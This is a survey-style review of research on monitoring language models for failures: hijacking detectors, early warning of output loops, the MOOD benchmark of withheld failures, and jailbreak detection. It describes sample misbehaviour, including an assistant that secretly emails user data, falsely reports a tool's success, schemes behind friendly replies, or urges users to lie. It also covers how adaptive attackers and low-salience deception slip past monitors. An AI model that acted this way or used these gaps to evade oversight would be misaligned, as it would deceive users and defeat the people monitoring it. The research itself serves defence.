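Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,686 recorded AgentDojo sessions. The detectors did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors of the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so these designs can learn to detect AgentDojo's hijackings. The benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, how their sessions were produced and how they define a hijacking, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

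AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reads only the request and the agent's actions, not the planted text, which probably makes it less dependent on the quirks of one benchmark. The comparison may overstate its advantage somewhat, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

Even so, most of its alarms would be false. At a 2% attack rate on AgentDojo, precision would be 0.096 with Llama, an openly available model. With Claude it would be 0.320, but the same combination reached only 0.054 on AgentDrift. A developer therefore has to check the false-positive rate on the company's own traffic.

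AlignmentCheck also had a written description of the failure, because someone at Meta had already thought of hijacking. Tests that withhold whole types of failure come closer to measuring how well a detector catches failures that nobody has described.

### Detecting a failure and warning of it

A system can prevent a failure only if the alarm comes in time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three tasks for a monitor that reads a language model's response as the model writes it. The monitor can classify the finished response, detect a failure that has already started, or warn before a failure starts. AUROC does not measure when the alarm comes. Some scoring rules for sensor data also leave out timing, because they credit a detector with finding a whole fault if it flags any moment of that fault.

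The PREWARN evaluation method requires responses in which someone has marked the token where each failure begins. It sets the alarm threshold on healthy validation responses, at a false-positive rate of 5% in the main tests, and then compares the time of the first alarm with the start of the failure.

This method was tested on repetitive loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its limit of 4,096 tokens. Three small open models each answered 3,630 prompts ten times. People checked every test response that ran to the limit and confirmed or corrected the labeled start of the loop.

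A rule that raises an alarm when a response reaches the token limit had an AUROC of at least 0.9988 on all three models, because every loop runs to the limit and hardly any healthy response does. But its median alarm came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop had started, which is too late to be useful as a warning.

Linear probes on the models' activations also had AUROCs above 0.99, but their timing differed between models:

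| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

Mistral's activations may contain little or no sign of a loop until it begins, in which case no probe could warn of it reliably. Early warning also worked poorly on new kinds of prompt. On two prompt sources held out of training, Llama's share of early alarms fell to 20% and Mistral's to 12%, although the probes still caught nearly every loop.

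The probes were trained on responses in which loops had been marked, so they needed examples of the failure. De Negri and colleagues also tested fixed formulas that measure repetition or the model's uncertainty, which needed marked responses only to choose a few settings. None warned of loops much more often than random alarms did. An alarm based on unusually low uncertainty (low perplexity), for instance, distinguished Apertus's looping responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.997, but the median alarm came 536 tokens after the loop had started, too late to prevent it.

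Loops may be easier to predict than other failures. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined failed dialogues and agent tasks and found that only a few turns, which tended to come late, had much bearing on the failure. If the decisive mistake comes in the last step, a monitor has almost no earlier evidence on which to base a warning.

### After the alarm

Schirmer and colleagues list three responses to an alarm: stop the output, pass the case to a stronger automatic check, or ask a person to review it. A system can also switch to a safer fallback, such as a fixed refusal or a simpler program. The right response depends on how precise the alarms are and how much harm a wrong interruption does. If 99.9% of alarms are false, it may be reasonable to run a second check that costs a fraction of a cent, but not to cancel a payment every time. Even a good detector can do harm when its alarms lead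 to interventions. Gao cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 that could make agents succeed less often in this way.

A second check can make the workload manageable. In the example of a million conversations, suppose it sends reviewers 90% of the real failures and only 1% of the false alarms. Reviewers then get about 100 false alarms and four failures, instead of 10,000 false alarms and four or five failures. This assumes that the second check is as accurate on the first detector's false alarms as on other normal conversations. It probably isn't, because a conversation unusual enough to trigger one detector often triggers another.

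Reviewing also produces labels. Feng and colleagues suggest adding verified harmless cases to the normal data. This works if the developer adds them to the detector's training data, but they should not go straight into the calibration set. Suppose a developer starts with 9,999 randomly chosen calibration cases and adds 100 reviewed false alarms, the highest scorers among a million normal conversations. To raise an alarm at the one-in-10,000 level, a new case must now outscore all 10,099, so the real false-positive rate drops to about one in a million and the detector misses many failures. The developer should instead retrain the detector and calibrate it on a fresh random sample of recent normal cases.

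Some detectors learn from deployment without reviewers. In *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila began with a detector trained only on healthy chest X-rays and gave it ten batches of 50 unlabelled scans, a fifth of which showed disease. After each batch, the detector labelled the scans itself and trained on those labels. Its FPR@95, averaged over the whole period, was 35%, compared with 54% for a fixed detector based on Mahalanobis distance. On X-rays of fingers the figures were 38% and 47%, and on photographs of retinas 62% and 71%. Part of the difference comes from a better initial detector.

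Training a detector on its own labels is risky, however. Of six other methods that used the deployment scans, four did worse on average than the unchanged detector. The approach also depends on abnormal cases being common. Doorenbos and colleagues label a case abnormal if it scores above 95% of the normal training data. In a batch of 50 scans, ten of them diseased, this mislabels about two healthy scans. If only one case in 100,000 is a failure, it mislabels about 5,000 normal cases for every failure, so most of the cases the detector learns to treat as abnormal are normal.

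Human labels avoid this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) has people label only a few of the most informative deployment cases and reports better detection. *Rapid Response* (2024) cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks more than 15-fold using one example of each attack strategy, either by retraining a guard model or by writing text-matching rules. The retrained guard model handled unseen variants of the same strategies noticeably better than the rules did.

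*Rapid Response* depends on somebody noticing the first example. Catching that example is perhaps the most useful job for a detector built without examples, and regular updates do not remove the need to catch it. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a classifier trained once eventually becomes ineffective as jailbreaks change, and that updating works because the changes are mostly gradual. The paper says its updating method would do poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared.

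## Do novelty detectors catch unforeseen misbehaviour in language models?

To test whether a monitor catches unforeseen misbehaviour, testers need failures that they know about but that are missing from the monitor's training data. For their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), published in May 2026, Feng and colleagues withheld seven failures from the training data of their own classifiers. Finding failures that existing guard models were not trained on would instead require a separate research project, and developers would probably train the next guard models on the results.

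### Seven withheld failures

The training prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. A language model answered them with a requested level of harmful intent. Another model then scored how harmful each reply really was, and the researchers used that score to label the conversation safe or unsafe. The withheld failures look like this:

| Failure | Test conversations | Example |
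|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A request to sabotage an airliner's navigation arrives in a simple letter code, and the assistant answers it |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 1,458 | A playlist function returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready |
| Tool deception, hidden calls | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant quietly emails the user's data to someone, then answers |
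| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code that pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's visible reasoning plans to lead an angry driver into danger, and its reply sounds friendly |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant lavishes praise on a user who asks about skipping a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Asked about returning an item without a receipt, the assistant urges the user to lie and make a scene |

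The prompts for jailbreaks, tool deception and insecure code differ from the training prompts. Scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies occur on prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and only the reply is unusual.

The language model searched the training data for the withheld failures and usually matched under 1% of cases. However, it matched 2.9% of the sampled guard-training conversations to the description of jailbreaks and 7.8% to the description of controlling replies. Even if most of these matches were mistakes, some real overlap with controlling replies would not be surprising, because the training set contains many deliberately harmful replies to the same sort of prompt.

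### Adding the two scores together

The guard model is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added two OOD detectors to it. One is the conversation's perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, including the user's messages. The other is the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's last-token activations for the conversation to those for the safe training conversations.

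The scores have different scales, so the combined monitor uses a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

When both detectors are used, S_OOD is the average of their normalised scores. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 safe, familiar test conversations raise an alarm, then choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at that threshold. They use no withheld failures to choose λ, so a developer could set it the same way before seeing any new failure.

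If λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6, an ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of −5 + 6 = 1. A familiar harmful conversation with a guard score of 3 and the same distance gets 9 and raises an alarm. A lie about a failed function call, with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 90, gets 4 and raises no alarm. Its distance would have to exceed 110 to make up for the guard model's mistake.

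Summing the two scores differs somewhat from the paper's motivating idea, which is to flag a conversation if it looks unsafe *or* unfamiliar. Under an either-or rule with separate thresholds, a distance of 90 might be enough to flag a conversation on its own. But the two detectors would have to share the 1% false-alarm allowance, so familiar harm might get through more often. The published comparisons all use the sum.

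### What the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The last column gives recall for a language model that rates conversations against a written constitution, without a guard model.

| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Constitution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
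| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |
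| Average over the seven withheld failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 13.6% |

The published averages match the individual results only if they include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every guard model catches about 91% of the time. Without those conversations, the guard model's average falls from 38.8% to 31.3% and the full combination's from 45.7% to 39.2%, so the monitors miss more than the published averages suggest. The gain from OOD detection rises slightly, from about seven points to nearly eight.

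Almost all of the gain from adding the two detectors to the guard model comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies. The guard model catches less than 3% of insecure code and of both kinds of tool deception, with or without the detectors.

Some of the gain on scheming may come from detectors responding to the format of those conversations, in which the assistant writes out its private reasoning before it replies. Feng and colleagues have no matching set of harmless replies with written-out reasoning, so we can't tell how many of those would also raise an alarm.

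The gain also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. These are published averages, again including familiar harm:

| False-positive rate | Guard alone | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 50.2% |

(The paper gives the middle figure for the combination as 45.7% in one place and 44.8% in another.) A guard model allowed to flag 2% of safe conversations does nearly as well as the combination at 1%, so on familiar traffic, adding the OOD detectors roughly halves false alarms for a similar detection rate. At 0.5%, the combination's advantage shrinks to under two points. That threshold is imprecise because it rests on about 11 safe conversations, but operators of a service with millions of conversations a day would want a false-positive rate far below 0.5%, and the paper has no results there.

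### Why lies about tools get through

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is a weaker signal when only a few of them are unexpected. Feng and colleagues coloured the tokens in two conversations by how unexpected they were. In one, a user boasts of 13 murders and the assistant responds with effusive admiration, so unexpected tokens appear throughout the reply. In the other, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. A person would immediately notice the mistake, but very few of the tokens are unexpected. Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, perhaps because function descriptions and calls follow a rigid format that is easy to predict.

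To explain the Mahalanobis results, the researchers plotted 200 conversations from each test set using a few principal components of the activations in their largest Qwen guard model, which has 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, so their activations looked fairly ordinary. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away, and the detector increased recall by the largest factor on these two.

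The largest relative gains can be misleading because recall on those failures started at or near zero. For this model, Mahalanobis distance raised recall on insecure code from 0.0% to 3.2%, leaving nearly 97% undetected. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The plot helps explain why sycophancy gained little, but not why the monitor still misses almost all of the failures that lie clearly off the line. One possible reason is that the monitor adds the guard score to the distance, so a confidently safe score can cancel a large distance. Another is that the plot shows only a few directions, while the distance adds up thousands, most of which vary for harmless reasons.

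The paper also points out that a network's activations can merge distinctions that its training did not require, as with the image classifier whose features for dogs and cats overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector's results depended heavily on which activations it used. Its six versions used either the pre-trained or the guard model, with one of three ways of summarising the tokens. Only the chosen version, which used the guard model's last token, gave a substantial gain, raising the average over the seven withheld failures from 31.3% to 38.1%. The other five raised it to between 31.9% and 33.4%. The chosen version was also the best on familiar unsafe conversations, but only by 0.2 points, so a developer without the withheld failures would have had weak grounds for choosing it.

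### False alarms on Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure how often novelty detectors flag inputs that are unfamiliar but safe. They kept the same thresholds, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
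| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% |

If 1% of a service's traffic came from a language like this, the Mahalanobis combination would produce about as many false alarms on that 1% as on all the other traffic combined. A monitor that blocked flagged replies would in effect shut those users out.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data removed most of the problem, and average recall on the failures did not change. So few examples can be enough because they stretch the detector's idea of normal variation. Suppose a developer fits the Gaussian to 40,000 safe conversations whose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili lies 100 units away in that direction. Twenty Swahili examples raise the variance there from 1 to about

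1 + 20 × 100² / 40,000 = 6,

so the Swahili distance falls from 100 to 100/√6, or 41. Any failure that shifts the activations in the same direction also becomes harder to detect. The unchanged recall suggests that the withheld failures mostly lie in other directions, but none of them was in Swahili. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations at all. The guard model's perfect record on the harmless ones could mean that it understands them, or that it scores anything in Swahili as safe.

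Someone also has to collect the 20 examples. This is easy when the harmless novelty is a language, because a developer can recognise and name it. Real traffic might also include new file formats, jargon from an unfamiliar profession or a tool that now returns its results in a different order, and each could need its own review.

### Ensembles, larger models and more kinds of failure

The researchers built an ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models. With Gemma 2 9B, its average recall on the withheld failures was 29.5%, slightly worse than the 31.3% for a single model. The five models' scores were highly correlated. All five began as the same pre-trained network, so they probably generalised in much the same way. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ensemble did about two points better than a single model.

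Feng and colleagues also repeated the main tests with six base models. The table gives average recall over the seven withheld failures, recalculated to exclude the familiar ones. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate guard model for each failure, adding the other six to its training set.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + both OOD detectors | Guard trained on the other six failures |
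|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, OOD detection improves recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is true of the Qwen models, where the smallest combination reaches 29.9% and the largest guard model alone reaches 28.5%, but not of the Gemma models. The smallest Gemma combination reaches 27.4%, and a guard model less than five times its size does better without any OOD detector. On the largest Gemma model, the two detectors together add almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

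Off-the-shelf guard models may gain even less from size. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that each look harmless. When shown all the steps, Qwen3Guard models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15.3% and 16.6% of the tasks, which suggests that their training data limits them. The best guard model in the test flagged 27%.

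#### Do the other failures teach anything general?

The results in the last column of the table above are better than the OOD detectors' results for every base model. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the extra training, because some withheld failures resemble one another. For Gemma 2 9B, for example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

To separate this resemblance from a more general benefit, Feng and colleagues trained further guard models that each saw just one extra failure. The "union" is the share of a withheld failure that at least one of the six relevant models catches. The "all-but-one" model sees all six extra failures at once. If it catches clearly more than the union, variety itself must have helped. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

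| Withheld failure | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming for all six base models. It also helped with hidden tool calls here, except for the two larger Qwen models. For the other failures, the two columns are close or the union does better, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone.

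However, the test probably underrates diverse data. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. If they raise false alarms on different conversations, the union could flag as many as 6% of safe ones, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. In that case, a single model that matches the union has done better than the table implies. The paper does not give the union's false-positive rate.

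Transfer may also depend on what the builders withhold from training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a guard model handled three of four withheld harm topics about as well as when it had trained on them, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. When the topic is new, the model's task is still to recognise a harmful request. Noticing that an assistant has lied about a function call is a different task because it requires comparing two parts of a conversation, which the original MOOD training set doesn't train a guard model to do.

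### Monitors with a written constitution

The constitution-based monitor in MOOD uses no labelled examples of harm. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the base models to follow general instructions, gave them written principles and asked for a rating from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). With Gemma 2 9B, the monitor caught 13.6% of the withheld failures on average. With the other five base models, it caught no failures, familiar or withheld.

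A recall of exactly zero probably has more to do with the ratings than with the models' judgement. The researchers report that they had to set an extreme threshold because the Gemma model sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings. If 30 of the 2,160 safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag any conversations while keeping false alarms below 1%. Even so, the 9B version caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other monitor in that comparison. A general principle against deceiving users covers secret emails even if its author never thought of them.

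A second prompt asked the models how certain they were that a conversation was acceptable. Adding this uncertainty to the Gemma 2 9B guard score raised average recall on the withheld failures from 31.3% to 34.0%, and it flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. Mahalanobis distance raised recall more but falsely flagged far more of the Swahili conversations.

Larger models apply written rules much better than smaller ones. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), general models with about 70 billion parameters were over 88% accurate at judging compliance with written policies, compared with 61% to 69% for models with 3 to 8 billion. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as plain harm classifiers, outperformed specialised products, some of which missed nearly all straightforward harmful prompts. It tested only single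 user messages, so its results don't show how well these models detect sycophantic or deceptive replies.

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested replies using Jev, a model that answers each question about a conversation with a probability instead of a written verdict, which avoids many identical ratings. They asked it one generic question per benchmark, such as whether a reply shifts its answer towards the user's stated belief. Across 31 benchmarks of failures including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection, the median AUROC was 0.886, with no training examples. The probabilities ranked cases well but did not give a usable threshold, so Guo and colleagues recommend fitting one on ten labelled cases. A developer with only normal data could instead choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate. Because each question describes a particular failure,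 the result measures detection only of failures that someone can describe.

The information available to the monitor mattered more than the wording of the question. On one privacy benchmark, giving Jev the list of secrets the assistant was supposed to keep raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. MOOD's tool-deception conversations already contain the error message or the secret call, so a capable model has the evidence it needs to catch the lie. The weak results of small models on these conversations are therefore a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform with the same constitution.

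Frontier models make mistakes with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of about 20 rules and asked for the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, was right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Exact agreement is a hard standard, since a model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get all of them right only 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. A monitor that only has to decide whether *any* rule was broken could do much better, but the fall to 12.9% suggests that models may be less reliable with policies unlike anything in their training.

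Training matters as well as size. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models trained to classify text under a policy the developer supplies. When they had to match the correct label under several policies at once, the larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. The general models they were built from, which have the same numbers of parameters, managed 32.5% and 32.1%, so training in how to apply policies helped far more than a sixfold increase in size. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the safeguard models where developers lack enough samples to train a classifier for each risk, as is normally the case with a failure nobody has seen.

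### Should OOD detection be a standard part of monitoring?

Feng and colleagues conclude that novelty detectors should be added to guard models. Combining a guard model with both detectors, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, worked better than the guard model alone for every base model, although the difference was negligible on the largest Gemma. Mahalanobis distance adds very little computation because it reuses activations that the guard model has already computed. Perplexity adds more because a second language model has to read each conversation.

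The MOOD experiment cannot show how much these detectors would add to a production monitor trained on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD training set contains. The all-but-one guard models are the closest to such a monitor, but the paper reports no test of them with OOD detectors attached. The two approaches seem to have different strengths. For Gemma 2 9B, the OOD combination caught more jailbreaks than the all-but-one model (70.0% against 61.2%), while the all-but-one model caught far more scheming and tool deception. They might therefore work well together, but a broadly trained guard model may also leave fewer failures for a novelty detector to catch.

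The withheld failures are also less novel than a truly unforeseen failure would be, because the base models' pre-training data probably included descriptions of them. The controlling replies, for example, were inspired by a widely reported 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Image detectors improved sharply when pre-training had included the test classes, and a similar effect could be helping these monitors, even though their recall is low on several sets. Recall may well be below 39% on a failure that nobody has written about.

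The false-alarm rate is even less certain than the benefit, because it was measured on only one harmless change, a switch to Swahili. The three figures for Mahalanobis distance range from 7.6% to 98.4%, depending on whether the detector had 20 examples of Swahili. A fairer test would use many harmless changes, including some that closely match the failures, such as honest reports of failed function calls and secure answers to the same coding questions. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports using Mahalanobis distance to choose which logged conversations people should review, but not to block replies automatically. In review, a large batch of harmless Swahili conversations would take an afternoon to check and would provide the 20 examples the detector needs.

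## Are adversarial inputs and new jailbreaks detectable as outliers?

An attacker can look through many harmful inputs and submit one that seems normal to the detector, whereas a rare accident involves no such selection. Suppose a detector has 95% recall on a random sample of attacks. An accident from the same source would escape it 5% of the time. If an attacker tries 50 of those attacks and the detector's results on them are independent, at least one escapes with probability

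1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

These attempts would also raise about 47 alarms, so an operator who reviews accounts instead of single messages might notice them. But recall on a fixed collection of attacks will usually overstate recall against someone who chooses new ones, because attackers shift towards inputs that the detector does not flag. In the likelihood-ratio test, this means that the density of failures q(x) is no longer fixed.

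An attacker can only choose from inputs that make the system fail. If all of those inputs are strange, the attacker can't find one that looks normal.

### A robust detector is also a slow classifier

Adversarial images are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Attackers who knew how the early detectors for these images worked defeated many of them, though researchers had hoped the images would at least be easy to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem that makes the detectors' failures less surprising.

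Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make, on some agreed measure of distance. A classifier that can also reject inputs is robust at ε on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. An ordinary classifier has to give the right label every time, which looks much harder. But anyone who has a detector that is robust at ε can use it to build an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2:

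1. Run the detector on the incoming picture x̂. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the detector accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To see why this works, take a picture x on which the detector is robust at ε, and suppose the attacker moves it by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different picture x′ first, but

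d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, so its label for x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust.

Suppose pictures are points on a line, the original is at 10 and ε is 4. The detector labels points from 9 to 11 "cat", rejects all others between 6 and 14, and labels points above 14 "dog". If the attacker moves the picture to 12, the classifier searches from 10 to 14 and finds only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 13, the classifier searches from 11 to 15 and might return "dog", so the guarantee covers only half the distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

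The search is too slow to run in practice. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can move up to four levels either way, there are about 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, pictures to check. The theorem still helps test whether a detector's published results are plausible. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, a claim to detect attacks at ε is about as bold as a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2. He acknowledges that nobody has proved extra computing power can't help.

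He applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error).

For one CIFAR-10 detector, this gives a robust accuracy of 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56% at half the distance, where the best known classifier had 10%. The same detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

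The published results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, though one implied a robust accuracy of only 7%, compared with 5% for the best existing classifier. For another, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018, the figures were 81% and 59%. The results were inflated mainly because most of the papers tested fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

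The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. Letting a system reject inputs therefore doubles the distance it can handle, but no more. Results for systems with mathematically proven robustness closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and one such detector had 37% against changes of up to 8.

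### Text has no agreed distance

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from x to x′ is never longer than going through x̂. It also requires the correct label to stay the same within that distance. Tramèr points out that the first condition fails for adversarial patches, where an attacker covers one small area of a picture. Patches in two opposite corners are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both corners has to be nearly as large as the picture.

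For text, the number of changed words obeys the triangle inequality. But changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a jailbreak can completely reword a harmful request without changing what it asks for. A distance based on meaning would work better, but researchers have not agreed on one. A jailbreak also does not have to be a small change to any normal prompt. The theorem therefore does not show that detecting jailbreaks is as hard as building a model that resists them.

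The lesson about fixed attacks does apply to text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to each one.

### Do jailbreaks have to look strange?

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that jailbreaks are outliers because a prompt must depart from the patterns of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If being an outlier means having high perplexity, this is true of only some jailbreaks.

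Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested twelve families of published jailbreaks on four models. One of their detectors looks for stretches of text with high perplexity, and they set its threshold to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts. On three of the models, it caught every example of the family that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Across the other eleven families, its average recall was only 4% to 10%, depending on the model.

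*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that jailbreaks written by hand tend to have low perplexity while harmless prompts have fairly high perplexity, so a perplexity detector ranks the harmless prompts as more suspicious. Ordinary users make typing errors and paste in fragments, whereas someone writing a jailbreak may produce several careful paragraphs. Such a jailbreak could still be unusual in its meaning, which perplexity measures poorly.

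### Withholding one type of jailbreak

A classifier trained on known jailbreaks might recognise a new type by what it shares with the old ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, using about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts from public collections. For each of five types of jailbreak, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, on data that excluded that type, then tested it on the excluded type.

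| Withheld type | Recall |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

When Hawkins and colleagues split the prompts at random, so that every type could appear in training, average recall was 98%. Withholding a type therefore reduced recall only slightly. Recall was lowest for ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. The researchers consider this the most distinct type and conclude that the classifier is less likely to detect more distinct strategies. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on one type, for which they had only ten hand-labelled examples.

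The withheld types may not have been very new to the classifier. Three of the five belong to the same broader group, so when one of those was withheld, the other two stayed in the training data. Many of the jailbreaks also share vocabulary, including references to OpenAI, ethics and guidelines. The researchers labelled most of the jailbreaks with other classifiers, which were a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a withheld type probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

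By comparison, the guard model in MOOD, which was not deliberately trained on jailbreaks, caught only 46% of them. The two studies used different prompts and models, but the gap suggests that training on some types of jailbreak helps a great deal in detecting others.

Even near-perfect results need cautious interpretation when the training and test prompts come from the same collections. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from training and raised no false alarms. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the test did not measure false alarms on new kinds of normal traffic.

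Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, measured how much a detector's performance depends on training with prompts from the same datasets it is tested on. He trained linear probes on a model's activations for 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and ordinary use. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test, but fell to 0.912 when he withheld one whole dataset at a time from training.

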